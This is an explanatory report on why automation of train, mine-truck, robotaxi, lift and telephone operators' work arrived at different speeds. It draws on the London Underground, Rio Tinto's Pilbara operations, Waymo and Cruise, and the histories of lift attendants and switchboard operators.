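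In 2020 the press obtained an internal study by Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground. The study estimated that unattended trains across the network would cost £7 billion and called them "poor value for money", according to BBC News' *Driverless trains 'poor value' says leaked TfL study*. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reported a net cost of £5.6 billion after extra revenue and lower running costs, so the financial benefits would have covered only about a fifth of the outlay. The study rated trains with an attendant aboard "reasonable value" if TfL introduced them as part of a wider line upgrade.

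TfL had its own reasons to resist a policy that ministers were pushing, and the study was never meant for publication. But the government did not produce a better case. It made work on driverless trains a condition of TfL's pandemic funding, and in November 2024 Mayor Sadiq Khan ended that work, saying conversion would cost billions of pounds per line, The Independent reported. The Department for Transport had led the study behind his decision, according to CiTTi Magazine's *TfL's driverless train plans shelved*. TfL had earlier sent a team to Paris to learn from the conversions there. The team's hosts said that they themselves could not have justified a retrofit of the kind London was considering, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall*.

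On the Piccadilly line, the upgrades needed for driverless running are not happening together. TfL is replacing trains that date from 1973, which should be the ideal time to convert the line, but the signalling upgrade it would also need had neither approval nor funding in December 2025, according to TfL's *Piccadilly Line Upgrade Programme* (2025). In a May 2026 reply to an information request, reproduced by the blogger clondoner92 (2026), TfL said that driverless running needs suitable trains, suitable signalling and platform doors. Of these, the Piccadilly line is getting only the trains. Their design allows for later conversion, but TfL would then have to pay for the signalling and platform doors without the savings of doing everything together.

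### Main-line railways and Rio Tinto's ore trains

Main-line trains share their tracks with other operators' trains, stop at stations with open platforms and pass through places where people, vehicles and animals can get onto the line. A metro can shut out most of these hazards. A national railway would have to shut them out over thousands of kilometres, or give its trains sensors good enough to cope with them.

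Some main-line railways now use automatic driving on the sections that most resemble a metro. In 2017 RATP introduced it, with a driver aboard, on the central section of the RER A, a regional line that carries more than a million passengers a day across Paris. It cut two minutes from the journey between Vincennes and La Défense. London's Elizabeth line also has automatic driving in its new central tunnels. Since these trains continue onto older track where they need a driver, the operator would gain little by running the central section without one.

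The mining company Rio Tinto runs trains with nobody aboard on its private railway in Western Australia. The AutoHaul trains are 2.4 km long and carry iron ore from 16 mines to two ports. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, set the routes. Unlike a sealed metro line, the railway has 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. Cameras on each locomotive send live pictures to the operations centre. The Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul* reported that the trains had covered more than three million kilometres by June 2019.

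Rio Tinto's automation of its Pilbara railway took about a decade from proposal to completion, even though the railway had a single owner and carried no passengers. According to Computerworld's *Rio Tinto’s ‘world’s biggest robot’ makes first driverless delivery*, testing began in earnest in 2014, software problems delayed it in 2016, and the trains ran automatically with drivers aboard in 2017. Regulators approved the system in May 2018. Briginshaw reported in *Rio Tinto completes Pilbara automation* that the first loaded train ran that July and that the company completed the system in December.

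AutoHaul cost US$940 million for 1,700 km of railway, or about $550,000 per kilometre. TfL's estimate for the Underground's roughly 400 km of route works out at more than £17 million per kilometre. Much of the difference comes from carrying passengers, since an ore train needs no platform doors, escape walkways or evacuation staff. Rio Tinto could also profit more from automation. It already used driverless trucks in its mines, and because it controlled the mines, trains and ports, it could benefit directly when ore arrived faster and more regularly.

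## How did mine haul trucks lose their drivers?

Rio Tinto began trials of driverless haul trucks in Western Australia's Pilbara region in 2008, ten years before its first loaded driverless ore train, part of its AutoHaul system, ran. A large haul truck carries up to 300 tonnes of ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or dump, returns empty, and repeats the trip day and night. The route is short, but unlike a train, a truck has to steer, and its roads move as the pit grows. Mining companies removed the drivers mainly by changing the mine to suit the truck.

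### One trip without a driver

To set up an autonomous haulage system, staff survey the mine's roads and draw the lanes, junctions, loading areas and dumps on a digital map. They have to keep updating the map because excavators move and old roads disappear. A central computer assigns each truck an excavator and a destination, and the truck follows a preset course using satellite positioning. According to *Rio Tinto rolls out 'world's biggest robot' in Pilbara*, Rio Tinto's system tracks the location, speed and direction of every vehicle at all times.

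As the truck drives, the system marks out the stretch of road the truck is about to use, which miners call its permission line. If another vehicle crosses the line, the truck brakes.

People can enter the trucks' zone only under strict rules. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* described a visit to Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto mine with more than 50 driverless trucks. The reporter's vehicle needed high-accuracy satellite positioning to pass the gate, and a controller confirmed by radio that it appeared on the system. The software placed a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and trucks slowed or stopped to stay clear of it. A screen in the cabin showed the permission lines of nearby trucks, and every vehicle had a red button that could stop the system.

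The trucks also carry lasers and radar to detect anything that isn't on the map. If a rock falls off one truck, the next one stops. It doesn't have to identify the object or find a way round it, because someone can drive out and clear the road. The sensors sometimes stop a truck unnecessarily, and the BBC reporter saw a couple stop because of a rough surface.

These trucks meet the standard for full autonomy because nobody has to be ready to take over immediately. *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, a guideline from the Australian regulator NSW Resources, uses a similar definition, under which an operator may supply a destination but "is not needed to assert control" while the machine works.

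### Changing the mine to suit the truck

A mine needs a reliable wireless network, a control room, controlled entrances and new traffic rules before it can run driverless trucks. In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum warned companies not to treat automation as a "plug and play" system. It told them to tailor the mine's layout to the machines and to consider separate roads for light vehicles with drivers. A new mine can plan for this from the start, while an existing one may have to convert in phases.

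A mining company can make these changes because it controls the whole site. As Nordqvist (2026) noted in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do*, the operator sets the traffic rules, restricts access and trains everyone who comes in. It can require every vehicle to broadcast its position, which no city could require of its pedestrians and cyclists. These controls remove most of the situations in which a truck would have to interpret what other people are doing, so its software can be much simpler than a self-driving car's.

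A haul truck can also usually stop safely in a mine, whereas an airliner can't stop in flight. The owner loses production while the truck is stopped, but nobody is aboard, and the trucks behind it can wait.

The department recommended that driverless operations be at least as safe as conventional ones, even if the communications link failed. It called automation a commercial decision, but companies had to show in a project plan that they could manage the change safely. Airlines have much less freedom to decide how many pilots they carry.

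### From a Texas quarry to thousands of trucks

Engineers built trucks that could haul rock without drivers long before mines bought many of them. The US manufacturer Caterpillar first tested one in Arizona in about 1989, according to its *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise*. In 1994 and 1995, two of its prototypes carried more than 5,000 production loads around a 2.6-mile course at a Texas limestone quarry (Robotics and Automation News, 2022). Caterpillar announced a product in 1996, but one of its directors said the company "didn't start in earnest until 2012" (quoted in Doyle, 2016, *How Cat is using the 793F haul truck to bring automation*).

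Caterpillar's Japanese rival Komatsu held its first major trial at an Australian coal mine in 1995. Womp's *Autonomy Gradually Gains Momentum* quoted a Komatsu manager saying the system could handle no more than four trucks. To run more, Komatsu needed fleet-management software, which it had almost no experience writing. According to Komatsu (2026), it formed a partnership with a specialist firm, Modular Mining Systems, in 1996 and launched the first commercial system in 2008, 13 years after the trial.

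Sales were slow at first. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) puts the world total at 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, including 706 in Australia. The market research firm GlobalData has recorded much faster growth since then, across three editions of *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (July 2024, 2025 and 2026). Mining Technology broke down the 2025 edition's total by country.

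| July | World | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

These counts include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the necessary equipment but may still have drivers, so the number running without drivers is lower. The counts may also miss some trucks. GlobalData counted 305 at Rio Tinto in July 2025, although the BBC had reported more than 360 there when the world total was just above 2,000. Some of the growth in China's count may come from analysts finding trucks that were already at work.

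Even so, the rise in China is too large to be mainly a counting error. Mining Technology reported in 2025 that the number of driverless haul trucks worldwide would reach nearly 5,000 by the end of 2030, but GlobalData's count passed that figure by July 2026. Driverless metros, by contrast, had grown much less than was forecast in 2018.

Most haul trucks still have drivers. In China, roughly 10% are driverless (Reuters, *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year*, 2026), which would leave about 35,000 trucks with drivers, based on GlobalData's count. In Australia, well over 10% of haul trucks were autonomous or ready for autonomy in late 2025 (Robarts, *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, 2025). Worldwide, the share for trucks, surface drills and underground loaders combined was 4.2%, including machines that people operate remotely.

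The share of driverless trucks can be far higher within one company. Around 2019, Rio Tinto expected 30% of its haul trucks to be driverless by the end of the year. The BBC later reported that 84% of the trucks at Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines were driverless, and Nordqvist, citing the company, put the share at about 90% in July 2026.

### Why growth outside China is slow

The number of driverless trucks outside China rose by 15% in the year to July 2025 but by only 6% in the following year, when mines added 99. If savings on wages determined how quickly mines adopted driverless trucks, Australia should be adding them faster than China. CiDi, a Chinese supplier of driverless mining systems, said in 2024 that its equipment paid for itself in 18 months and would do so much faster in countries with expensive labour, such as Australia, according to XM's *Baidu-backed Chinese autonomous trucking firm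 expects to be profitable in 2025*.

One reason it isn't may be that the easiest mines have already converted. The big Pilbara iron ore mines have long lives, large fleets and round-the-clock shifts, and at 90% automation Rio Tinto has few drivers left to replace there. The remaining mines are often smaller, and much of the cost of automation doesn't depend on fleet size. If a network, a control room and new roads cost $20 million, that is $400,000 a truck for a fleet of 50, but $4 million a truck for a fleet of five. Caterpillar is trying to adapt its system to quarries, beginning with four trucks at the US company Luck Stone, and has noted that such sites have fewer trucks and don't haul 24 hours a day.

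Robarts also attributed the slow early take-up to poor connectivity, the difficulty of fitting new systems to old equipment, and uncertain returns. Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, also cited regulation and a skills shortage. Regulation is unlikely to be the main obstacle in Western Australia, where Rio Tinto has automated nearly its whole fleet under the state's rules.

Some mining companies have abandoned driverless trucks or plans to use them. Whitehaven Coal introduced them at its Maules Creek mine in New South Wales, but had to keep them apart from trucks with drivers. That limited the space for moving loads and contributed to a cut in forecast output in 2023, according to Mining Review's *Driverless truck issues reduce coal production*. The company returned to drivers in early 2024. Its managing director said the greater availability of workers had influenced the decision,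 according to AMSJ's *Employer cancels driverless truck plan at coal mine*. Anglo American dropped a plan for its Dawson coal mine in Queensland after a study found it uneconomic, according to QMEB's *Central Queensland coal mine ditches driverless trucks*.

Chinese mines have had a stronger push from government. CiDi's chief executive, Albert Hu, told Cooper in *Autonomous mining's next challenge* that officials set targets for the share of mining equipment that should be driverless in particular regions by particular years, largely for safety. China also has some enormous open-pit coal mines, which can spread the fixed costs over more trucks. One, Baishihu, had 420 driverless trucks in 2025, more than all of Canada. Young reports in *CiDi drives beyond China with new British partnership* that competition among Chinese suppliers is eroding CiDi's profit margins. That competition probably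 also lowers prices for mines.

Chinese suppliers may also need to make fewer changes to a mine. CiDi told Cooper that 56 of its trucks had worked among roughly 500 vehicles with drivers at one coal mine, which would avoid Whitehaven's space problem. If other suppliers can safely do the same, more existing mines could convert.

Growth elsewhere may pick up anyway. The Australian miner Fortescue has arranged to buy 360 driverless battery-electric trucks between 2025 and 2030, although some may replace trucks that are already driverless. Mines can also convert their existing trucks. At Australia's Roy Hill mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

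### The jobs that remain

When the BBC visited Greater Nammuldi, about 400 people were on site at any one time, even though most of its trucks had no drivers. People still operated the excavators that loaded the trucks and the bulldozers that cleared the ground. Others maintained the roads, repaired machines and recovered trucks that had stopped.

Automation is reaching some of these jobs. Rio Tinto was testing a driverless water cart to keep down dust, and Komatsu now offers driverless water trucks. CiDi's customers most often combine driverless trucks with remotely operated excavators, which moves the excavator operator to safety but doesn't remove the job. At one Australian coal mine, a remote operator supervises up to four partly automated bulldozers, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues.

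The control room is a new workplace. Rio Tinto's centre in Perth has about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks. CiDi, a vendor, claims that one person can monitor around 100 of its trucks and that the ratio can rise further. The vendor's figure may not be comparable with Rio Tinto's, because a controller's work can include much more than watching trucks. One controller quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues described looking after 25 trucks and planning all their work, alongside a "builder", and called the job "relentless". In other research they cited, controllers often went up to six hours without a break because nobody could replace them. Giving each controller more trucks would therefore require better software or a different division of the work.

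Rio Tinto told the BBC that nobody had lost a job because of automation. Some drivers became controllers, some learned to operate excavators or bulldozers, and others went to mines that still used drivers. Shane Roulstone, a union representative, expected that jobs would eventually be lost as openings like these ran out.

### Productivity and accidents

The head of Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines estimated the productivity gain from automation at about 15%. Mining companies typically cite 10% to 30%, according to Robarts. These are the companies' own figures, and companies are less likely to publicise results from mines where automation disappointed.

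Much of the gain seems to come from longer working hours, since a driverless truck needs no meal breaks or shift changes. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one in 2017, with loading and hauling costs around 15% lower per unit, according to Mining Magazine's *Rio Tinto hits autonomous milestone*. If a conventional truck works 6,000 hours a year, 700 more is an increase of nearly 12%. When CiDi tested nine driverless trucks against nine ordinary ones over the same 16-hour day, the driverless trucks were only 4% more efficient, according to International Mining.

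The safety record is good, though it also rests largely on company data. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reported that the rate of haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90% over the four years spanning the switch to driverless trucks. Other changes at the mine may have contributed. Rio Tinto reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its conventional ones.

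Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also examined 53 incidents with driverless trucks that Western Australia's regulator had summarised between 2010 and 2021. These incidents cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, but they show where the altered workplace fails. In 18 cases a vehicle with a driver strayed into a truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. Before one of the collisions, in 2014, staff had released a new turning loop in the software without marking the junction on the ground. A truck turned across the path of a water cart whose driver did not know about the loop, and at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time.

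Ten more trucks lost traction on wet roads. The controllers cannot see or feel the road surface, so they depend on people at the mine to tell them when to slow the trucks down.

Workers can also misunderstand what a stationary truck will do. In December 2019, two trucks lost communication and stopped, and two workers went to move them manually. When the workers switched off their own vehicles, the protective bubbles around those vehicles disappeared. The trucks returned to autonomous mode and moved forward as one worker entered a cab and the other was about to climb aboard. WorkSafe Western Australia (2025) recommended that mines clearly define when a truck is safe to approach and make that state recognisable to someone standing beside the truck.

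## Why did self-driving cars arrive so much later than forecast?

Mining companies could keep pedestrians, cyclists and untrained drivers away from their driverless trucks, but a self-driving car has to share the street with all of them. Researchers had vehicles driving themselves on roads in the 1980s, and several company leaders expected driverless cars to be common by about 2020. Waymo opened a public taxi service with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Six years later, it had about 4,000 cars across the United States.

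### From the autobahn to Phoenix

In 1986 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that could drive itself on roads. A year later the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns told a robotics conference that his vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on the autobahn near Munich. In his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled hearing the announcement and called the demonstration "monumental".

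The US defence research agency DARPA then held a series of races. In 2004 the best entry covered less than eight miles of a desert course about 140 miles long. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and six finished a mock-city course among other traffic in 2007. Google hired some of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009.

Google's cars soon drove well enough to impress experts. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software team, rode in one around Palo Alto in about 2014 and found nothing to fault. He thought the technology "was very close", he said in an interview quoted in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, a sceptical 2025 blog essay.

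The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), Waymo opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a driver in 2020, compared with 20.9 million in 2024.

### Forecasts made between 2015 and 2019

| Year | Forecast or plan | What happened |
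|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017 and regulators' approval a year later | In 2026 Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still needed constant supervision |
| 2018 | Waymo: deals for up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Chrysler | Waymo had about 2,000 cars in August 2025 and 4,000 in October 2026 |
| 2019 | Musk: a million Teslas in 2020 able to drive so reliably that "no one needs to pay attention" | There were none |
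| 2019 | Chris Urmson, former head of Google's project: tens of thousands of self-driving vehicles within five years | Waymo's fleet was still only about 2,000 a year after the deadline |
| 2019 | Brooks: no driverless Tesla taxis on public streets at the end of 2020 | Correct |

Musk's forecasts come from press reports that Brooks quoted, and Urmson's from an interview that a reader posted beneath the article. Brooks was collecting failed forecasts to make a point, so his list isn't a fair sample of what experts believed. The Waymo deals described in the sceptical essay set upper limits on purchases, so they are better evidence of what the company hoped for than of what it firmly predicted.

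The first driverless service arrived by about 2020, as some people had expected, but forecasts of driverless cars in large numbers were wrong by years. Urmson warned in 2018 that building the cars would take about as long as getting the technology to work. In 2019 he said driverless cars would phase in over 30 to 50 years, which may still prove accurate.

Karpathy's faultless ride helps explain the optimism. A good ride mostly shows that a car can handle ordinary traffic. Before removing the driver, the company also needs to know how the car handles events that occur once in a hundred thousand miles. Karpathy estimated that each tenfold cut in failures took about as much work as the one before, and that his team at Tesla managed two or three such cuts in five years.

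Expansion also takes work in each new place. Waymo relies on detailed maps, which it updates often, and limits the streets its cars can use. The sceptical essay argued that Waymo's engineers must be tuning the software street by street, but this was a guess, since the company discloses little about its methods.

### The companies that gave up

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and Lyft sold its own to Toyota. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. Apple later dropped its car project.

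The largest failure was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that investors had valued at $30 billion. In 2023 it had 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 more in Texas and Arizona. One of its cars hit the back of an articulated bus because the software had predicted the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct readings from the car's laser sensor. On another occasion, about 20 cars lost their connection to the control centre and blocked traffic. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, described both incidents in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

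On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe response to a collision, but the software had not recognised where she was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped all driverless operation that month, and General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024.

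Cruise may have been expanding too fast for its technology. Teoh and colleagues found 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that were, or may have been, serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo. Cruise didn't publish its mileage, so outsiders can't convert these counts into comparable rates. Guillaud's *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Cruise also had 1.5 workers per car to support its fleet. At that ratio, removing the driver would not have saved any labour.

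### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of new debt (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It had added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Most of these cities have few self-driving cars. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. These three areas have about two-thirds of the fleet, while several of the newest service areas have only dozens of cars each.

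Waymo operates about one in 72,000 of the roughly 290 million vehicles registered in the United States. Its share of the driving is larger because taxis are on the road for long hours. Judging by its cumulative totals, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, or about one of every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. That share is still very small, but the mileage is as much as Waymo drove without drivers from 2021 to 2024.

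California publishes the most detailed figures. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Growth was much slower after the spring, with September's weekly average only 8% above April's and third-quarter rides 3% below the second quarter's. Waymo stayed off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, which probably explains part of the dip.

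In the same quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles with no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous one. Any taxi has to drive some miles empty to reach its next customer, and human drivers for Uber and Lyft in California drove nearly 40% of their miles empty in 2018, according to the state's Air Resources Board. But Waymo's share rose while its mileage grew by 18% and its rides fell. Hubbard suggested that the fleet might have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo might have been using cars to prepare for new areas. If the fleet did outgrow demand, a fleet of 20,000 would need many more customers, and better software alone would not attract them.

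### What remote assistants do

Waymo uses remote assistants but no remote drivers. An assistant might choose a lane for a car that is unsure how to proceed, or draw a path around an obstruction. The software can reject the advice.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty in February, when the company had 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, compared with one controller for every 25 driverless trucks at Rio Tinto. At Waymo's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 assistants on duty. Some of the 70 also deal with crashes and emergency services, so fewer than 70 are free for routine questions.

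It is harder to establish how often the cars need help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. For Waymo, California's data show 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or about one every 200 miles. If that rate had applied to the four million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in February, each assistant on duty would have handled fewer than two stops an hour. Waymo may keep extra staff for surges, or its cars may also get help without stopping, which this count would miss.

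Karpathy said in 2025 that companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". That was a fair description of Cruise but fits Waymo less well. A remote assistant who answers occasional questions for dozens of cars does far less work than dozens of drivers would. The assistant also doesn't have to take over immediately if something goes wrong, so the cars still count as Level 4.

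The advice can still affect safety. US investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The senator's office pointed out that all the companies had said their software would ignore dangerous advice.

Besides assistants, Waymo also needs cleaners, mechanics and other depot staff. Outsiders can't calculate how much labour the company saves per ride without knowing how many of these workers it needs.

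### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The company counts its own crashes using reports required by federal law, and human crashes using police records from the same counties. It excludes freeways from the human figures and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

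On this basis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death. The second figure means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report, so the count could be missing a few, but with eight serious crashes the reduction would still be 86%.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, instead read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and counted doubtful cases as reportable. They calculated rates only for Waymo because no other company published its mileage. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million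 miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

Waymo had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in both comparisons, but the size of the gap differed, most of all in San Francisco. Waymo put the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's rate was much lower than the human rate in both cases. Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries accounts for some of the difference between the two human rates. Its weighting towards busy city streets probably accounts for much of the rest, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. For all reportable crashes, with or without injuries, the IIHS researchers found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and none in Austin, though the Austin result rests on two Waymo crashes.

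Both studies have other limitations. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat the average without being as safe as a careful driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Neither study covers enough miles to show much about deaths, because average American drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

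Crash rates also leave out the disruption that stationary cars cause. Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Guillaud recounted that they did so again on 4 July 2026, when fireworks disrupted them and the traffic jams drained their batteries. San Francisco's mayor then urged Congress to regulate driverless taxis. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) linked such problems to expansion, which puts more cars in more cities, where they encounter more situations their designers did not expect.

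### Tesla, China and driverless lorries

Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to supervise. Its cars use cameras and relatively cheap hardware, while Waymo's also have radar and laser sensors. Tesla told the senator's office in March 2026 that its remote staff could drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. The low speed suggests that they do this to move stuck cars rather than to run the normal service, but Tesla refused to say how often they step in.

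Chinese companies have reached a similar stage to Waymo. Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, when Waymo's total was probably about the same. Some are also expanding abroad. The Star reported in August 2026 that Uber and Pony AI, another Chinese operator, would put 2,000 driverless taxis on European roads.

Lorries have taken longer, although motorway driving looks simpler than city driving. A loaded lorry needs much more distance to stop, and it can't safely wait in a motorway lane while someone works out what to do. Waymo abandoned its lorry programme in 2023, and Pronto AI switched to trucks for mines and quarries. Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer.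 Aurora said the observer wasn't needed for safety and would not drive, but an observer costs a haulage company about as much as a driver.

### Taxis and private cars

Most new cars can now steer and control their speed on a motorway, and Tesla's system also handles city streets. Nearly all of these systems are Level 2, so the driver must supervise at all times. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022, but it worked only on motorways and at low speeds. Driver supervision is far from a perfect safeguard. Cummings, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2023, counted at least 25 deaths in the United States linked to automated driving features, most of them in cars that people were supposed to be supervising.

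Robotaxis and private cars developed differently partly because their owners gain different things from automation. Suppose a taxi runs 16 hours a day and a driver costs $20 an hour. Removing the driver saves about $117,000 a year, which can pay for expensive sensors, remote assistants and a depot. The driver of a private car is unpaid and usually making the trip anyway, so removing the need to watch the road would make the journey more pleasant but wouldn't save the owner any wages.

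A taxi company can also refuse trips outside the area where its cars can drive themselves. Private buyers expect to drive anywhere, and a carmaker can sell them a Level 2 system that works almost everywhere because the driver handles whatever the software cannot. To reach Level 4, the carmaker must either restrict where the system works or build software that can handle those situations without the driver.

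Private cars have plateaued at partial automation. Their software does more of the driving each year, but every car still needs a driver. Driverless taxis arrived much later than forecast but are now spreading. Waymo's fleet doubled in the 14 months to October 2026, although its plan for 2027 requires the fleet to grow fivefold over a similar period.

Private cars could go from partial to full autonomy more suddenly than robotaxi fleets can grow. Waymo has to buy and equip each additional car, while Tesla has already sold millions that can receive new software over the air. Karpathy considers Tesla's approach more scalable, partly for this reason. Fully autonomous software would still have to work on the hardware in those cars, which Musk expected it to do by 2020.

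## Which jobs did automation finish?

Machines eventually replaced elevator operators, the telephone operators who connected local calls, and the people who helped computers choose chess moves. Airliners, trains and self-driving cars are familiar examples of partial automation partly because removing their operators has taken so long. Anyone who looked only at such cases would conclude that automation nearly always stalls.

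| Job | First working machine | People generally gone | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lift attendant | About 1900 | 1970s | 70 to 80 years | Automatic doors, and controls that could cope with busy buildings |
| AT&T operator connecting local calls | 1889 | 1978 | 89 years | Better switches, a redesigned telephone service and larger local networks |
| Human partner of a chess computer | 1997 | By about 2017 | 20 years at most | Stronger programs |

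### Lift attendants

Inventors began patenting push-button lifts in the 1880s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray. In John Clark's 1886 design, the rider had to hold the button down until the car reached the right floor. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button for each floor, which the rider had to push only once. By the early 1900s, people were using push-button lifts without attendants in private houses and small apartment buildings.

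These lifts were unsuitable for an office tower. They answered one call at a time, could stop level with the floor only if they ran slowly, and relied on passengers to open and close the doors. In 1925 engineers at Otis, the leading manufacturer, designed a system that picked up everyone going the same way and shared calls among several cars. New levelling equipment let fast cars stop accurately. Owners had a reason to buy the new system, since Gray cites a 1927 estimate that attendants for an apartment building with two lifts cost about $4,000 a year.

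But Otis's engineers were still reluctant to remove the attendant from large buildings, and passengers in the version without one still had to work the doors. Power doors already existed, but Gray suggests they may have seemed unsafe without an attendant. Stephen Nichols, an Otis engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first lift without an operator to 1950, in a Dallas office building. Small buildings had used such lifts for decades, so he presumably meant the first complete system for a busy building. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that, according to Otis, its electronic controls made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time and cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with attendants.

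Public distrust, the popular explanation for the delay, did keep some attendants in work after automatic lifts could replace them. Henn (2015) reported for NPR that people took more than 50 years to become comfortable with automatic lifts, and that a stop button, a telephone and a recorded voice helped reassure them. The American manufacturer Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in 1954, and Otis followed a year later. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a New Yorker article from the time, which said that most new lifts in big buildings were automatic but would have attendants until owners thought their tenants were ready. Distrust explains less of the previous half-century, when no lift could have done the whole job in a busy building.

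Strikes are another common explanation, but the number of lift attendants kept growing after they won a strike in New York in 1934, which *Skyscraper Strike Ends* (1934) reported. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 87,000 attendants nationwide in 1940 and 97,000 in 1950. Gizmodo treats a later New York strike, in September 1945, as the turning point, and says it kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reports that the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration on the fifth day. The 1945 strike may have made owners keener to replace attendants, but a suitable system for large buildings was still several years away.

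After that system went on sale, the job declined quickly. The national count fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. In New York it fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in a news report that Realtime1960s reproduced. He expected the job to disappear from the city within a decade.

### Telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect calls without an operator. In later versions, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved a series of switches at the telephone exchange to connect the call.

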